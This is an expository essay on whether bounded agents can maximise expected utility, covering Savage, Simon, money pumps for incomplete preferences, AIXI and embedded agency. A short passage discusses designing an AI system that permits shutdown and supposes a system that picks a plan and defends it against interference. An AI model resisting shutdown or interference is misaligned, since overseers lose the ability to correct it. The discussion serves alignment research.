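# Can a Bounded Agent Maximise a Utility Function in a Complicated or Infinite World?

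## What maximising a utility function requires

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on what it should choose. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, and is usually a person. According to expected utility theory, the orthodox doctrine, an agent should choose the option whose possible results are best on average, weighting each result by its probability. This rule makes no allowance for how long the agent has to think or how much it knows. Real agents are bounded, meaning they have limited time, memory, information and computing power. Whether a bounded agent can follow the rule, or approximate it, depends on what the rule presupposes.

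### A decision with numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Her two options, which decision theorists also call acts, are to take it or leave it. The two states of the world, rain and no rain, are outside her control. Each option, paired with a state, yields an outcome, which is something she cares about for its own sake. Of the three possible outcomes, she prefers being dry and unburdened to being dry but burdened with an umbrella, and she prefers either to being wet. To prefer one thing to another is to judge it more desirable.

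A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that better outcomes get higher numbers. Suppose that wet gets 0, burdened gets 5 and unburdened gets 10, and that the chance of rain is 0.6. The expected utility (EU) of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(take) = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5

EU(leave) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

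So she should take the umbrella. But if the same three outcomes have utilities of 2, 4 and 8 instead, their ranking stays the same and the decision changes. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home.

The spacing between the numbers changed. On the first set, being burdened sits halfway up the scale from wet to unburdened, so it is worth as much to her as a fifty-fifty gamble between the two. On the second set it sits a third of the way up, so it is worth as much as a gamble with a one-in-three chance of being unburdened. Leaving the umbrella at home gives her a 0.4 chance of being unburdened. That is less than the 0.5 she needs on the first set but more than the third she needs on the second, so she takes the umbrella in the first case and leaves it at home in the second.

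Theorists also measure utility this way. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed measuring an outcome's utility by finding a gamble between a better and a worse outcome that the agent values equally to it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). The resulting scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, as temperature scales do. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change how the agent's options rank.

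### What the theorems prove

Nothing so far explains why an agent should care about the average rather than, say, the worst case. Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered this by starting from preferences alone. They considered an agent who compares lotteries, which are options that yield given outcomes with given probabilities, and laid down four conditions, or axioms.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or holds them equally good.
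- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then replacing A with B inside a larger lottery, and leaving the rest of that lottery alone, never makes it worse.

They then proved that preferences over lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The function is unique, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

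Some of the axioms are easier to defend than others. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who would swap A for B, B for C, and then C plus a small fee for A can end up with A again, minus the fee. Continuity implies that someone who wants ten dollars would accept a small enough risk of death to get it. Many people think this is false until they notice that they would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

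Independence is the axiom people most famously break. In a version of a problem due to the economist Maurice Allais, people choose between two lotteries, each decided by drawing one of a hundred tickets. One lottery pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the remaining 66. Many people take the sure $2,400. If those last 66 tickets instead pay nothing in both lotteries, many of the same people switch to the one with the $2,500 prize. No utility function *u* over sums of money fits both choices, because once the 66 shared tickets cancel out, the first choice implies that 0.34*u*(2,400) is greater than 0.33*u*(2,500) + 0.01*u*(0), and the second implies that it is smaller.

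In most decisions, the agent isn't given the probabilities, so the walker has to supply her own 0.6. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), therefore defined options as assignments of outcomes to states of the world, with no probabilities attached. He also required completeness and transitivity, but replaced independence with the sure-thing principle: if an agent would prefer one option whatever the answer to a question, she should prefer it before learning the answer. Formally, when two options have the same outcome in some states, the agent's preference between them must not depend on what that shared outcome is.

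Savage's remaining axioms are more technical. How good an outcome is must not depend on the state in which it occurs, and the size of a prize must not affect which event the agent would rather stake it on. The agent must prefer at least one option to another. A condition similar to continuity requires that the agent can divide the states into events of arbitrarily small probability, for instance by imagining more and more coin tosses. From the full set of axioms, Savage derived a utility function and a single probability function such that the agent ranks options by expected utility. The probabilities are derived from the agent's preferences, so someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails counts heads as more likely.

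This result requires the agent to have preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states. Three outcomes and ten states already give 3^10, or 59,049, such options, and many of them make no sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an "act" that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

### Describing a maximiser and being one

Both theorems show that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, then a suitable utility function exists. This does not imply that the agent has ever used that function to make a decision.

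To say that an agent maximises expected utility can be an as-if claim or a procedural claim. The as-if claim is that an observer can describe the agent's choices as if they maximised expected utility. The procedural claim is that the agent itself lists its options, works out the expected utility of each and picks the option with the largest. A walker who takes her umbrella whenever the sky is grey may fit the as-if description without calculating anything. Many decision theorists require only the as-if claim. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory*, for example, presents expected utility as a standard for assessing the results of decision procedures, and explicitly not as a procedure itself.

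The economist Milton Friedman made a similar argument about economics in 1953. He argued that we should judge a theory of the firm by whether its predictions are good enough for the purpose at hand, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. On that view, the fact that business people do not solve the theory's equations is no objection to it.

Herbert Simon challenged the procedural claim in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He listed what an agent must be able to do to choose by the classical rules. It must put a definite value on every possible outcome, which means specifying the outcomes exactly, with no room for unanticipated consequences. It must rank all of them consistently. It must also know which outcome each option leads to, or at least the probabilities. Simon reported a "complete lack of evidence" that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity.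 He admitted that his own evidence, which came from introspection and common experience, was thin, and he allowed that the unconscious might calculate better than the conscious mind.

More than twenty years later, Simon replied to Friedman directly in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). He pointed out that researchers can observe people as they decide, even second by second, so the procedural claim can be tested like any other. He added that most of the market data economists cite in favour of maximisation do not distinguish it from other ways of deciding. For example, demand for a good generally falls as its price rises. A population of maximisers would produce that pattern, but so would many other populations, as the economist Gary Becker had shown in 1962, because a higher price shrinks the set of things people can afford. Even shoppers who picked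 at random from what they could afford would, on average, buy less of the good.

None of this undermines expected utility as a standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* notes that Simon, in his early writings, continued to treat it as the norm for rational choice. But the as-if claim is open to doubt as well as the procedural claim.

The as-if claim is too easy to make true. If winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 is a different and worse outcome than simply winning nothing, the two choices in Allais's lotteries no longer conflict, and a utility function fits them both. We can make nearly any pattern of behaviour fit a utility function in this way if we can describe outcomes however we like. So calling someone an expected utility maximiser is informative only if something limits how finely outcomes may be described.

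Even if an agent's choices maximise some function, it does not follow that the agent should maximise it, or that the function captures what the agent believes and wants. Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism* (2011) that the theorems can neither characterise beliefs and desires nor justify the rule to maximise. Defenders reply that anyone who accepts the axioms as requirements of rationality is committed to preferences that fit the rule. That seems right, but the rule's justification then depends entirely on the justification for the axioms.

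Savage himself raised a difficult case for a bounded agent, in which a person must bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from mathematics she already knows, so the theory does not allow her to be uncertain about it. To comply, she must bet as if she had calculated the digit, even if calculating it would cost more than the prize. The theory thus assumes logical omniscience, which is knowledge of every logical and mathematical consequence of what one believes. An agent who lacks it will sometimes make choices that do not look like a maximiser's, so limits on computation can affect what an agent chooses as well as how it chooses.

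### Four conditions

For an agent to maximise expected utility in the procedural sense, four things have to hold.

1. A single utility function can express everything the agent wants. This fails if there is no answer to whether the life of an ascetic monk contains more good than the life of a happy libertine.
2. The agent can represent its options and the states of the world that bear on them. This fails for a shopkeeper who plans for good trade and for bad trade and never thinks of the flood that closes the shop.
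3. Every option has a definite expected utility, and some option has the highest. This fails in the St Petersburg game, a coin-tossing gamble whose average payoff is larger than any finite sum, if utility rises in step with money.
4. The agent can find that option with the resources it has. This fails in chess, where a best move exists in every position and a player must usually move without knowing which it is.

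The umbrella decision meets all four requirements, which is partly why it suits a textbook. Other decisions can meet only some of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility theory, lists four major challenges to the theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. All of these concern what the agent wants, what it believes, or whether the averages exist. An agent could face none of these challenges and still be unable to find its best option in time.

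Infinity matters to the third condition. If there are finitely many options, and the agent's preferences over them are complete and transitive, then at least one is best. The agent can find it by starting with any option and comparing its current choice with each remaining option in turn, keeping the better one each time (or either, if they tie). With *n* options, this takes *n* − 1 comparisons, and transitivity guarantees that the final choice is at least as good as all the others. Without transitivity, there may be no best option. For example, if B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, then each of the three is worse than another.

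With infinitely many options, there may be no best one, even if the agent's preferences are flawless. Suppose an agent can name any number below 1 and receives that much utility. Whatever number *x* it names, (*x* + 1)/2 is larger and still below 1. The set has no largest member, so more computing power would not help the agent find one. No utility in this example is infinite, or even large. An upper bound on utility does not guarantee a best option, because the options may approach the bound without reaching it. An infinite set of options can still have a best one. For example, if the agent may also name 1, then 1 is best.

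The fourth condition fails even though a best option exists. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal variations. A machine that examined a billion per second would need about thirty million years to go through them all. Many everyday problems are NP-hard, which roughly means that nobody knows a method for solving them whose running time stays manageable as they grow. Simon also tried a selective search on two chess positions, looking for a line that led to a clearly won game and then checking the opponent's replies. This reduced the number of variations to fewer than 100. Two positions are a small sample, and the method does not guarantee finding the best move, or even a winning one.

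In his Nobel lecture, Simon described two ways management scientists had built models that could produce decisions on the computers of the day. One was to keep optimising but simplify the model of the world until a computer could find the optimum. The other was to keep more of the world in the model and satisfice, which means searching until an option meets a set standard and then taking it. The first method finds the best option in the simplified model, but how good that option is in the actual world depends on what the model left out.

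## Whether complicated desires fit one utility function

To maximise expected utility, an agent needs one utility function that covers everything it wants. Most things worth choosing have many features, such as a flat's rent, commute and noise level. If 20 features matter to a tenant, and each can take 5 levels, there are 5^20 possible flats, or about 9.5 × 10^13. Ranking them at one per second would take her about three million years.

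She can have complete preferences without doing this. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a defence of the axioms of expected utility theory, Johan Gustafsson suggests that preferring one option to another means being disposed to rank it higher when comparing the two. A calculator stores a short method for adding numbers, not the sum of every pair. Similarly, the tenant needs only a method for comparing any two flats. Whether a short method exists depends on how her desires fit together.

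### Splitting utility by feature

In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out conditions under which a utility function has a short formula. One is utility independence, which a group of features meets if the tenant's preferences among gambles on those features don't depend on the levels at which the other features are fixed. If every group meets it, her utility function combines 20 one-feature functions and 20 weights. Each one-feature function gives 0 to the worst level and 1 to the best, which leaves 3 values to find. She therefore needs 60 values and 20 weights, or 80 numbers in total, instead of 9.5 × 10^13.

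The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum, in which *u*₁ is the utility of the first feature's level and *k*₁ is that feature's weight:

*u*(flat) = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + … + *k*₂₀*u*₂₀

A weighted sum requires a stronger condition, additive independence, under which preferences between gambles depend only on the probabilities of each feature's levels, taken one feature at a time. Suppose one coin toss decides between a quiet, bright flat and a noisy, dark one, and another decides between a quiet, dark flat and a noisy, bright one. Both give an even chance of quiet and an even chance of light, so a weighted sum rates them equally. A tenant who mainly wants to avoid a flat that is both noisy and dark will prefer the second toss, so no weighted sum can represent her preferences. Keeney and Raiffa's multiplicative formula, which requires only utility independence, still can.

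Some desires break utility independence as well. If she wants her bedroom and study on the same floor, she prefers a ground-floor bedroom when the study is on the ground floor and an upstairs bedroom when the study is upstairs. She can restore independence by treating the two rooms' positions as a single feature with 25 levels. But a desire about how all 20 features fit together could require a separate number for every flat. A utility function would still exist, though she might have no short way to write it down.

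### Preferences with gaps

A formula cannot determine which of two options an agent prefers if her own preferences leave the question open. Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and Ruth Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) both discuss the small-improvement argument. In one example, a graduate can become a lawyer or a clarinettist, and she prefers neither career to the other. If she were indifferent between them, an extra £1,000 on the lawyer's salary would make her prefer law, because she prefers law with the raise to law without it. But she has no preference even with the raise, so, assuming her preferences are transitive, she was not indifferent.

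Gustafsson says the graduate has a preferential gap, meaning that she considers neither career at least as good as the other. Raz takes such cases to show that the options are incomparable. Chang thinks they are comparable but "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equally good. On either view, the graduate's preferences violate completeness.

She may still be able to choose rationally. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) worked out the exact conditions under which arguments of this kind reveal incompleteness. They conclude that the arguments arguably pose a problem for rational choice only if the preferences are complete. The graduate's case suggests why. If her preferences were complete, she would have to be indifferent between the clarinet and law at either salary while preferring the higher salary, which violates transitivity. Her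 preferences are consistent if they are incomplete.

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Robert Aumann dropped completeness, kept suitable versions of the other axioms, and proved that some utility function still gives a higher expected utility to whatever the agent prefers. But a higher expected utility doesn't always mean that the agent prefers the option. The function must give both the clarinet and law a number, so it ranks one above the other or ties them, although the graduate does neither. If she maximises this function, she will never choose an option when she prefers another available one, but nobody can recover her preferences from it.

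A set of utility functions can also represent the gaps. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that, for any agent who meets the other axioms, there is a set of utility functions such that she considers one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. Suppose the graduate has two functions. Law scores 6 and 2 on them, law with the raise scores 7 and 3, and the clarinet scores 3 and 8. The raise improves law on both functions, but the clarinet scores lower than either version of law on the first function and higher on the second, so she doesn't rank it against either.

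An agent like this can rule out any option that another beats on every function in the set. She needs some other way to choose among the options that remain.

### Whether gaps lead to losses

That freedom to pick may be dangerous. Suppose the graduate holds an offer from a law firm. Someone offers to swap it for a clarinet post, and then to swap that post for the law job minus £100. Because of the gap, she may accept both swaps, which would leave her £100 worse off than when she started. Gustafsson admits that this is a poor way to exploit her, since she may also keep the clarinet post. He therefore designed a series of offers that, on his assumptions, forces her to pay. In the graduate's case, it looks like this.

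| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law, minus £100 | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Law, minus £200 | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Clarinet | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Clarinet, minus £100 | Law |

She reasons backwards from offer 4, where the gap lets her choose either way. At offer 3, refusing might therefore leave her with the clarinet minus £100, which is worse than the clarinet, and it can't lead to anything she prefers to the clarinet. So she would accept. At offer 2, she is therefore choosing between law minus £200 and the clarinet, and the gap again lets her choose either. At offer 1, refusing might leave her with law minus £200 and can't lead to anything she prefers to law minus £100. So she pays £100, even though she could have kept the law job without paying by refusing every offer.

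The argument needs all of the following premises.

- A small enough loss on either option leaves a preferential gap open.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free.
- It is irrational to give up an option for a choice between a second option and a slightly worse version of the first, and then to take the worse version.
- What it is rational to choose depends only on the options still ahead. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
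- If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
- Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.
- The agent reasons backwards, and expects to choose rationally as long as she has not yet chosen irrationally.
- The series of offers is possible, and preferences that force an agent into irrationality in any possible situation are irrational in every situation.

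Several of these premises together imply the cautious rule that the graduate follows at offers 1 and 3. She avoids a choice that might leave her worse off and can't leave her with anything she prefers, even if she is sure she would choose well later.

Elliott Thornley rejects separability in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He argues that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or pursue a strategy worse than another available to it. An agent with gaps can follow a simple rule of never choosing an option worse than one it earlier turned down. After refusing the clarinet at offer 3, the graduate will not accept the clarinet minus £100 at offer 4, so she keeps the law job. After refusing law minus £100 at offer 1, she will not accept law minus £200 at offer 2, and she can safely refuse every offer.

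Sami Petersen proves a more general result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under his rule, the agent chooses any plan that is acceptable now, unless that plan was worse at an earlier stage than another plan that is also acceptable now. An agent who follows this rule and plans by backward induction never ends up with a plan worse than another it could have carried out, even under uncertainty. The rule also never requires the agent to choose against its present preferences.

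Gustafsson answers that the law job at full salary is no longer available once the graduate has given it up, so letting it influence her is like honouring a sunk cost. But the rule only settles choices that her preferences leave open. The objection would be strong if the rule made her give up something she preferred. The money pump is therefore a reason to have complete preferences only for someone who already accepts separability, and an agent who rejects separability need not lose any money.

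The rule requires memory and foresight, and a bounded agent has little of either. In *Why not subagents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell claim that an agent who avoids dominated strategies must maximise a utility function. Thornley replied that they had considered only an agent that judges each trade by itself and refuses any that leaves it worse off according to one of its utility functions. Such an agent would refuse to swap law for the clarinet even if it could then swap the clarinet for law with a raise, while an agent that looks ahead would make both swaps.

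How often real agents meet such offers is a separate question. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig found little evidence that incoherent preferences are costly, or that people would fail to learn to avoid the costs. Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, so the frequency is irrelevant to him, but it matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to spend effort completing her preferences.

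Unclear beliefs can also leave gaps in an agent's preferences. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, note that some theories of ambiguous evidence allow incomplete preferences and others do not. They argue that agents with complete preferences can be exploitable too. Their agent would rather bet on a coin landing heads than on the existence of extraterrestrial life, and would also rather bet against heads than against extraterrestrial life. They show that she prefers one of two bets now but will prefer the other once she learns whether a certain proposition is true, whatever the answer. Foreseeing this, she pays a fee to avoid finding out. But an agent who could stick to her original plan would have no reason to pay, so this argument also depends on whether past plans may guide later choices.

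Another worry is that an agent with gaps in its preferences will come to behave as if it had none. Petersen gives the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it didn't prefer hay when it set off. The work was prompted by the problem of designing an AI system that lets people shut it down, and Thornley had proposed giving such a system incomplete preferences. A commenter replied that Petersen's point doesn't help with this problem. If the system picks a plan at the start and then defends it against interference, it matters little that another plan was also permissible. The commenter seems right about the design problem, but the mule's route still doesn't show that it preferred hay to water.

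### Moral principles that form a cycle

Peter Eckersley argues for gaps on moral grounds in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019). He begins with theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about ranking populations that differ in size and welfare. The simplest one shows that four principles conflict, though many people find each of them compelling. To illustrate the conflict, let 100 be a very high level of welfare, and let 1, 2 and 3 be very low but positive levels.

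1. Some population with everyone at 100 is at least as good as any population with everyone at a very low level.
2. Raising that population to 101 and adding people at level 1 does not make things worse.
3. If the added group is large enough, putting everyone at level 2 instead is at least as good.
4. Putting everyone at level 3 is better still.

The last three principles together imply that the large population at level 3 is better than the original population at level 100, which contradicts the first principle. So no complete and transitive ranking can satisfy all four.

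Eckersley concludes that automated systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a utility function. He proposes leaving some comparisons open, and proves that at least two links in the cycle must then be open. If only one were open, transitivity along the others would settle it. Alternatively, a system could assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Each ranking breaks at least one of the four links, so the four links' probabilities of being broken add up to at least 1, and at least one link is broken with probability 1/4 or more. For a cycle of *n* + 1 links, the bound is 1/(*n* + 1).

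These theorems are compatible with an agent having a utility function. Someone who thinks that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a small, very happy one can reject the first principle and rank every population consistently. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such an answer into a system while people disagree so deeply. That is a reasonable moral and political argument, but it doesn't follow from the theorems.

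Eckersley's proposals don't satisfy all four principles either. A principle that requires one population to be at least as good as another fails if the two are incomparable. If each ranking in the probabilistic version comes with utilities on a common scale, averaging them yields a single utility function again. Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would be less inclined to disempower others.

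### Whether any behaviour counts as maximising

A defender of utility functions might reply that all of these agents maximise one anyway. A history is a complete record of what an agent observes and does. A utility function can assign 1 to every history in which the agent always acts as it actually would, and 0 to every other history. The agent's actual behaviour then gets the highest possible expected utility. This works even for someone with cyclic preferences who pays to end up where she began.

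The construction is valid but, like redescribing the outcomes of Allais's lotteries, it makes the fit too easy. We can't use it to learn the agent's preferences among lotteries it never faces, which are the subject of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and of Savage's. We can't use it to predict anything either, because we need to know the behaviour before we can write down the function. An agent with two possible actions and two possible observations at each of 20 steps already has 4^20, or about 1.1 × 10^12, possible histories.

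Someone who pays to go round in a circle ends up where they started, with less money. No utility function fits this behaviour if utility can depend only on what the agent holds at the end and more money is better. Keeney and Raiffa's independence conditions also restrict the utility function, and a tenant's preferences can violate them. A utility function that ranks hay above water fits the mule's walk, but so does one that is defined on histories and does not refer to hay.

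### Values for propositions

Histories and complete worlds are also too large for a bounded agent to examine. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski criticises a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical description of the universe, a utility function assigns each world a number, and a program could calculate that number to any desired accuracy.

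The last requirement excludes some simple desires. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. We can write a world as a string of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day. A program looking for the 1 would never finish reading a world that contains only zeros, and it could not stop early and answer −10, because the 1 might come later. So no program can compute this utility function.

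Demski's alternative is a theory that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. It attaches both probabilities and values to propositions, such as "the flat is quiet", and does not require complete worlds at all. The value *V* of a proposition is what the agent expects if it is true. When propositions *A* and *B* can't both be true, the values must average correctly:

*V*(*A* or *B*) = [*P*(*A*)*V*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)*V*(*B*)] / [*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)]

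The tenant can therefore value a quiet flat without specifying its other 19 features. Acts are propositions too, so she doesn't need preferences over the nonsensical acts in Savage's theory.

The agent can now decide whether to press the button without evaluating an infinite string. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.1 chance that it will never press the button, and a chance of 0.9/2^*n* that it will first press it on day *n*. The chance that it ever presses the button is then 0.9, so its prospects are worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. After three days without pressing, they are worth about 0.6, and after five days about −5.6. Pressing the button immediately is worth 10, so the agent presses it.

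This depends on a convenient set of probabilities. One reviewer of the essay proposed a different case, in which the agent presses the button on day *n* if a randomly chosen computer program halts after *n* steps, and never presses it if the program runs forever. A program can compute the chance of a press on any given day, but not the chance that the agent ever presses the button, so the value of the agent's prospects is also uncomputable. The reviewer also doubted that we need uncomputable utility functions.

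Demski later conceded that he had set up a "false dichotomy" by combining the question of what has value with the question of what is computable. An agent can value propositions directly even if some utility function on worlds would yield the same values. His argument does show that the agent need not be able to compute that function. But the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms remain demanding. They require complete preferences over propositions, which the graduate who can't compare law with the clarinet lacks, and they assume that every proposition, however detailed, can be made more specific. Petersen uses a theorem by Richard Bradley that removes the completeness requirement and represents the agent by a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability function and a value function.

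## Agents that cannot model their whole world

Savage's theory needs outcomes that specify everything the agent cares about, and nobody can describe outcomes that fully. Winning a sum of money, for example, leaves open what the winner will buy and whether she will enjoy it. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage therefore distinguished the grand world, whose states include every relevant detail, from the small worlds in which people frame their decisions. Each state of a small world combines many states of the grand world. A consequence in a small world is an act in the grand world, because its value depends on details the agent has left out.

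### A finer description that reverses a choice

Suppose a traveller can take one of two free bets on a foreign election. The first pays 100 crowns, the local currency, if the government wins. The second pays the same if the opposition wins, which she thinks has a probability of 0.6. Her small world contains two states (who wins) and two consequences (100 crowns or nothing). She takes the second bet because it gives her a better chance of the prize.

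She then considers what the crowns will be worth when she gets home. They will be worth $100 if the currency holds and $20 if it crashes. She thinks the chance of a crash is 0.25 if the government wins and 0.75 if the opposition wins. So the prize is worth 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80 dollars on average after a government win, and 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20 = 40 dollars after an opposition win. If her utility rises in step with dollars, then:

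EU(bet on the government) = 0.4 × 80 = 32

EU(bet on the opposition) = 0.6 × 40 = 24

The first bet is now better, although she hasn't changed her mind about the election. Valuing the prize more carefully within the small world would not have helped. Receiving 100 crowns whoever wins is worth 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 40 = 56. If she uses that figure for the prize, the bet on the opposition still comes out ahead in the small world, by 33.6 to 22.4.

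The two levels always agree if the small world has the right probabilities and each consequence has the same expected utility in every small-world state. If the probability of a crash were 0.5 whoever won, the prize would have an expected utility of 60 in both cases, and the bet on the opposition would be better at both levels, with an expected utility of 36 against 24.

An agent can't check this condition by asking whether her small-world choices are consistent. Suppose the traveller always thinks in dollars, but we only see her bet in crowns. Her bets will fit an expected utility formula with probabilities of 4/7 for the government and 3/7 for the opposition, although she actually believes 0.4 and 0.6. Savage noticed that a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still yield the wrong probabilities. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory avoids this problem because it allows "100 crowns and the opposition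 wins" and "100 crowns and the government wins" to differ in value. But the traveller still has to get those values right, and they are averages over details she may not have considered.

Adding detail does not bring her steadily closer to the right answer, either. If she will spend the crowns before she leaves, and shop prices don't change after a crash, the prize is worth the same to her whoever wins, and the second bet is once again the better one. Savage had no general rule for when a small world is detailed enough, and thought that choosing one was a matter of judgement and experience. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their environment, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue that standard probabilistic reasoning still does not explain well when to switch from a rough model to a finer one. Others propose relying on simple rules instead of a model.

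### Considering every computable world

An agent could also avoid choosing a small world by considering every world that a computer program could produce. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an ideal agent, AIXI, that does this. AIXI combines expected utility with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Each environment it considers is a program that takes in the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. At each step, AIXI does the following:

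1. It gives each program a weight of 2^−*ℓ*, where *ℓ* is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program gets about one in a million.
2. It discards every program whose output would have differed from what it has observed so far.
3. For each plan, it averages the total future reward over the remaining programs, using their weights.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan.

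The rewards need a bound, because otherwise the averages in step 3 may not exist.

The weights limit how much the agent can lose by starting out ignorant. Each predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If a predictor with a weight of 2^−20 turns out to be excellent, the mixture of all programs scores at most 20 bits worse than that predictor in total, however long the sequence.

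Hutter says AIXI's major drawback is that no program can compute it. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this by contradiction in *On the Computability of AIXI*. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Then someone could write an environment that runs this program and gives a reward of 0 while the agent acts as AIXI would, but 1 at every step from the agent's first deviation onward. This environment is itself a program, so AIXI gives it some positive weight *w*. As AIXI keeps receiving zeros, it learns to predict them, and the value it expects from carrying on, on a scale from 0 to 1, eventually falls below *w*. But everything it has seen is consistent with this environment, where deviating would earn 1 at every step from then on, so the expected value of deviating is at least *w*. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

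A bounded agent might settle for an approximation. A function is limit computable if some program can keep revising its answer until it gets arbitrarily close to the right one, even if nobody can tell when it is close. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI, as originally defined for an infinite future, is not limit computable for at least some choices of programming language, and they identify two obstacles.

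- Two actions may have exactly the same value, and it is harder to establish a tie than to find the larger of two unequal values. An agent can avoid this by accepting any action within a small margin of the best.
- The original definition counts only rewards in futures that never end. Suppose one action pays 1, after which the environment ends, and another pays 0.01, followed by zeros forever. An agent following the definition takes the 0.01. Counting every reward the agent receives fixes this.

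With both changes, AIXI becomes limit computable, and the margin can shrink towards zero over time. But an agent that runs the program for a day can't tell whether the answer it gets is close to the best one. Much of the difficulty comes from the number of possible environments. If the agent already knows that it is in a particular computable environment that never ends, and it discounts future rewards in a computable way, a program can find a plan within any chosen margin of the best.

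### Agents inside their world

AIXI can consider every environment only because it is not part of any of them. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to someone playing a video game, who acts only through the controller and can hold the whole game in mind. A real agent is part of the world it has to model. A complete model of that world would have to include every detail of the agent, including the model itself, so it would leave no room in the agent for anything else.

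An agent with *n* bits of memory has 2^*n* possible memory states. If the rest of the world contains at least one bit, the whole world has at least 2^(*n*+1) possible states, so the agent can't have a separate memory state for each one. Adding memory doesn't help, because the new memory is also part of the world.

AIXI's guarantees also depend on it being outside the world. The theorems about how well it acts assume that the true environment is one of those it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 paper, points out that this assumption fails if the environment contains a second AIXI, because AIXI's behaviour is too complex for any environment it considers. Demski and Garrabrant note that the guarantee about predictions still holds, since it compares AIXI only with computable predictors. However, AIXI's probabilities may oscillate forever, its estimates of averages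 may be arbitrarily bad, and nobody knows whether its actions will be any good. Reflective oracles, a mathematical device that randomises wherever a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, let agents reason about others of their own kind, but those agents still need unlimited computing power.

Self-knowledge can prevent an agent from calculating an expected utility, even if the agent has enough memory. Suppose an agent may take $5 or $10, and it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $10. To find the expected utility of taking the $5, it must average over cases whose total probability is zero, so the formula gives 0/0.

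Using logic in place of probability can make things worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that looks for a proof that taking $5 would pay more than taking $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. With enough time to search, it takes the $5. Let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets nothing". If *P* had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of *P* would then be true, and so would the second half, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So a proof of *P* would make *P* true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself, so the agent finds a proof of *P*.

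Demski and Garrabrant accept that AIXI is an idealisation that nobody intends to run. They argue that it leaves out problems that a real agent has to solve, so a closer approximation to AIXI would not solve them.

### Betting on a digit of π

The counting argument does not rule out every accurate model. An agent could know the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe in a compact form, but be unable to work out most of their consequences. Standard probability theory cannot represent such an agent, because it assumes logical omniscience. Savage raised this difficulty with his bet on π.

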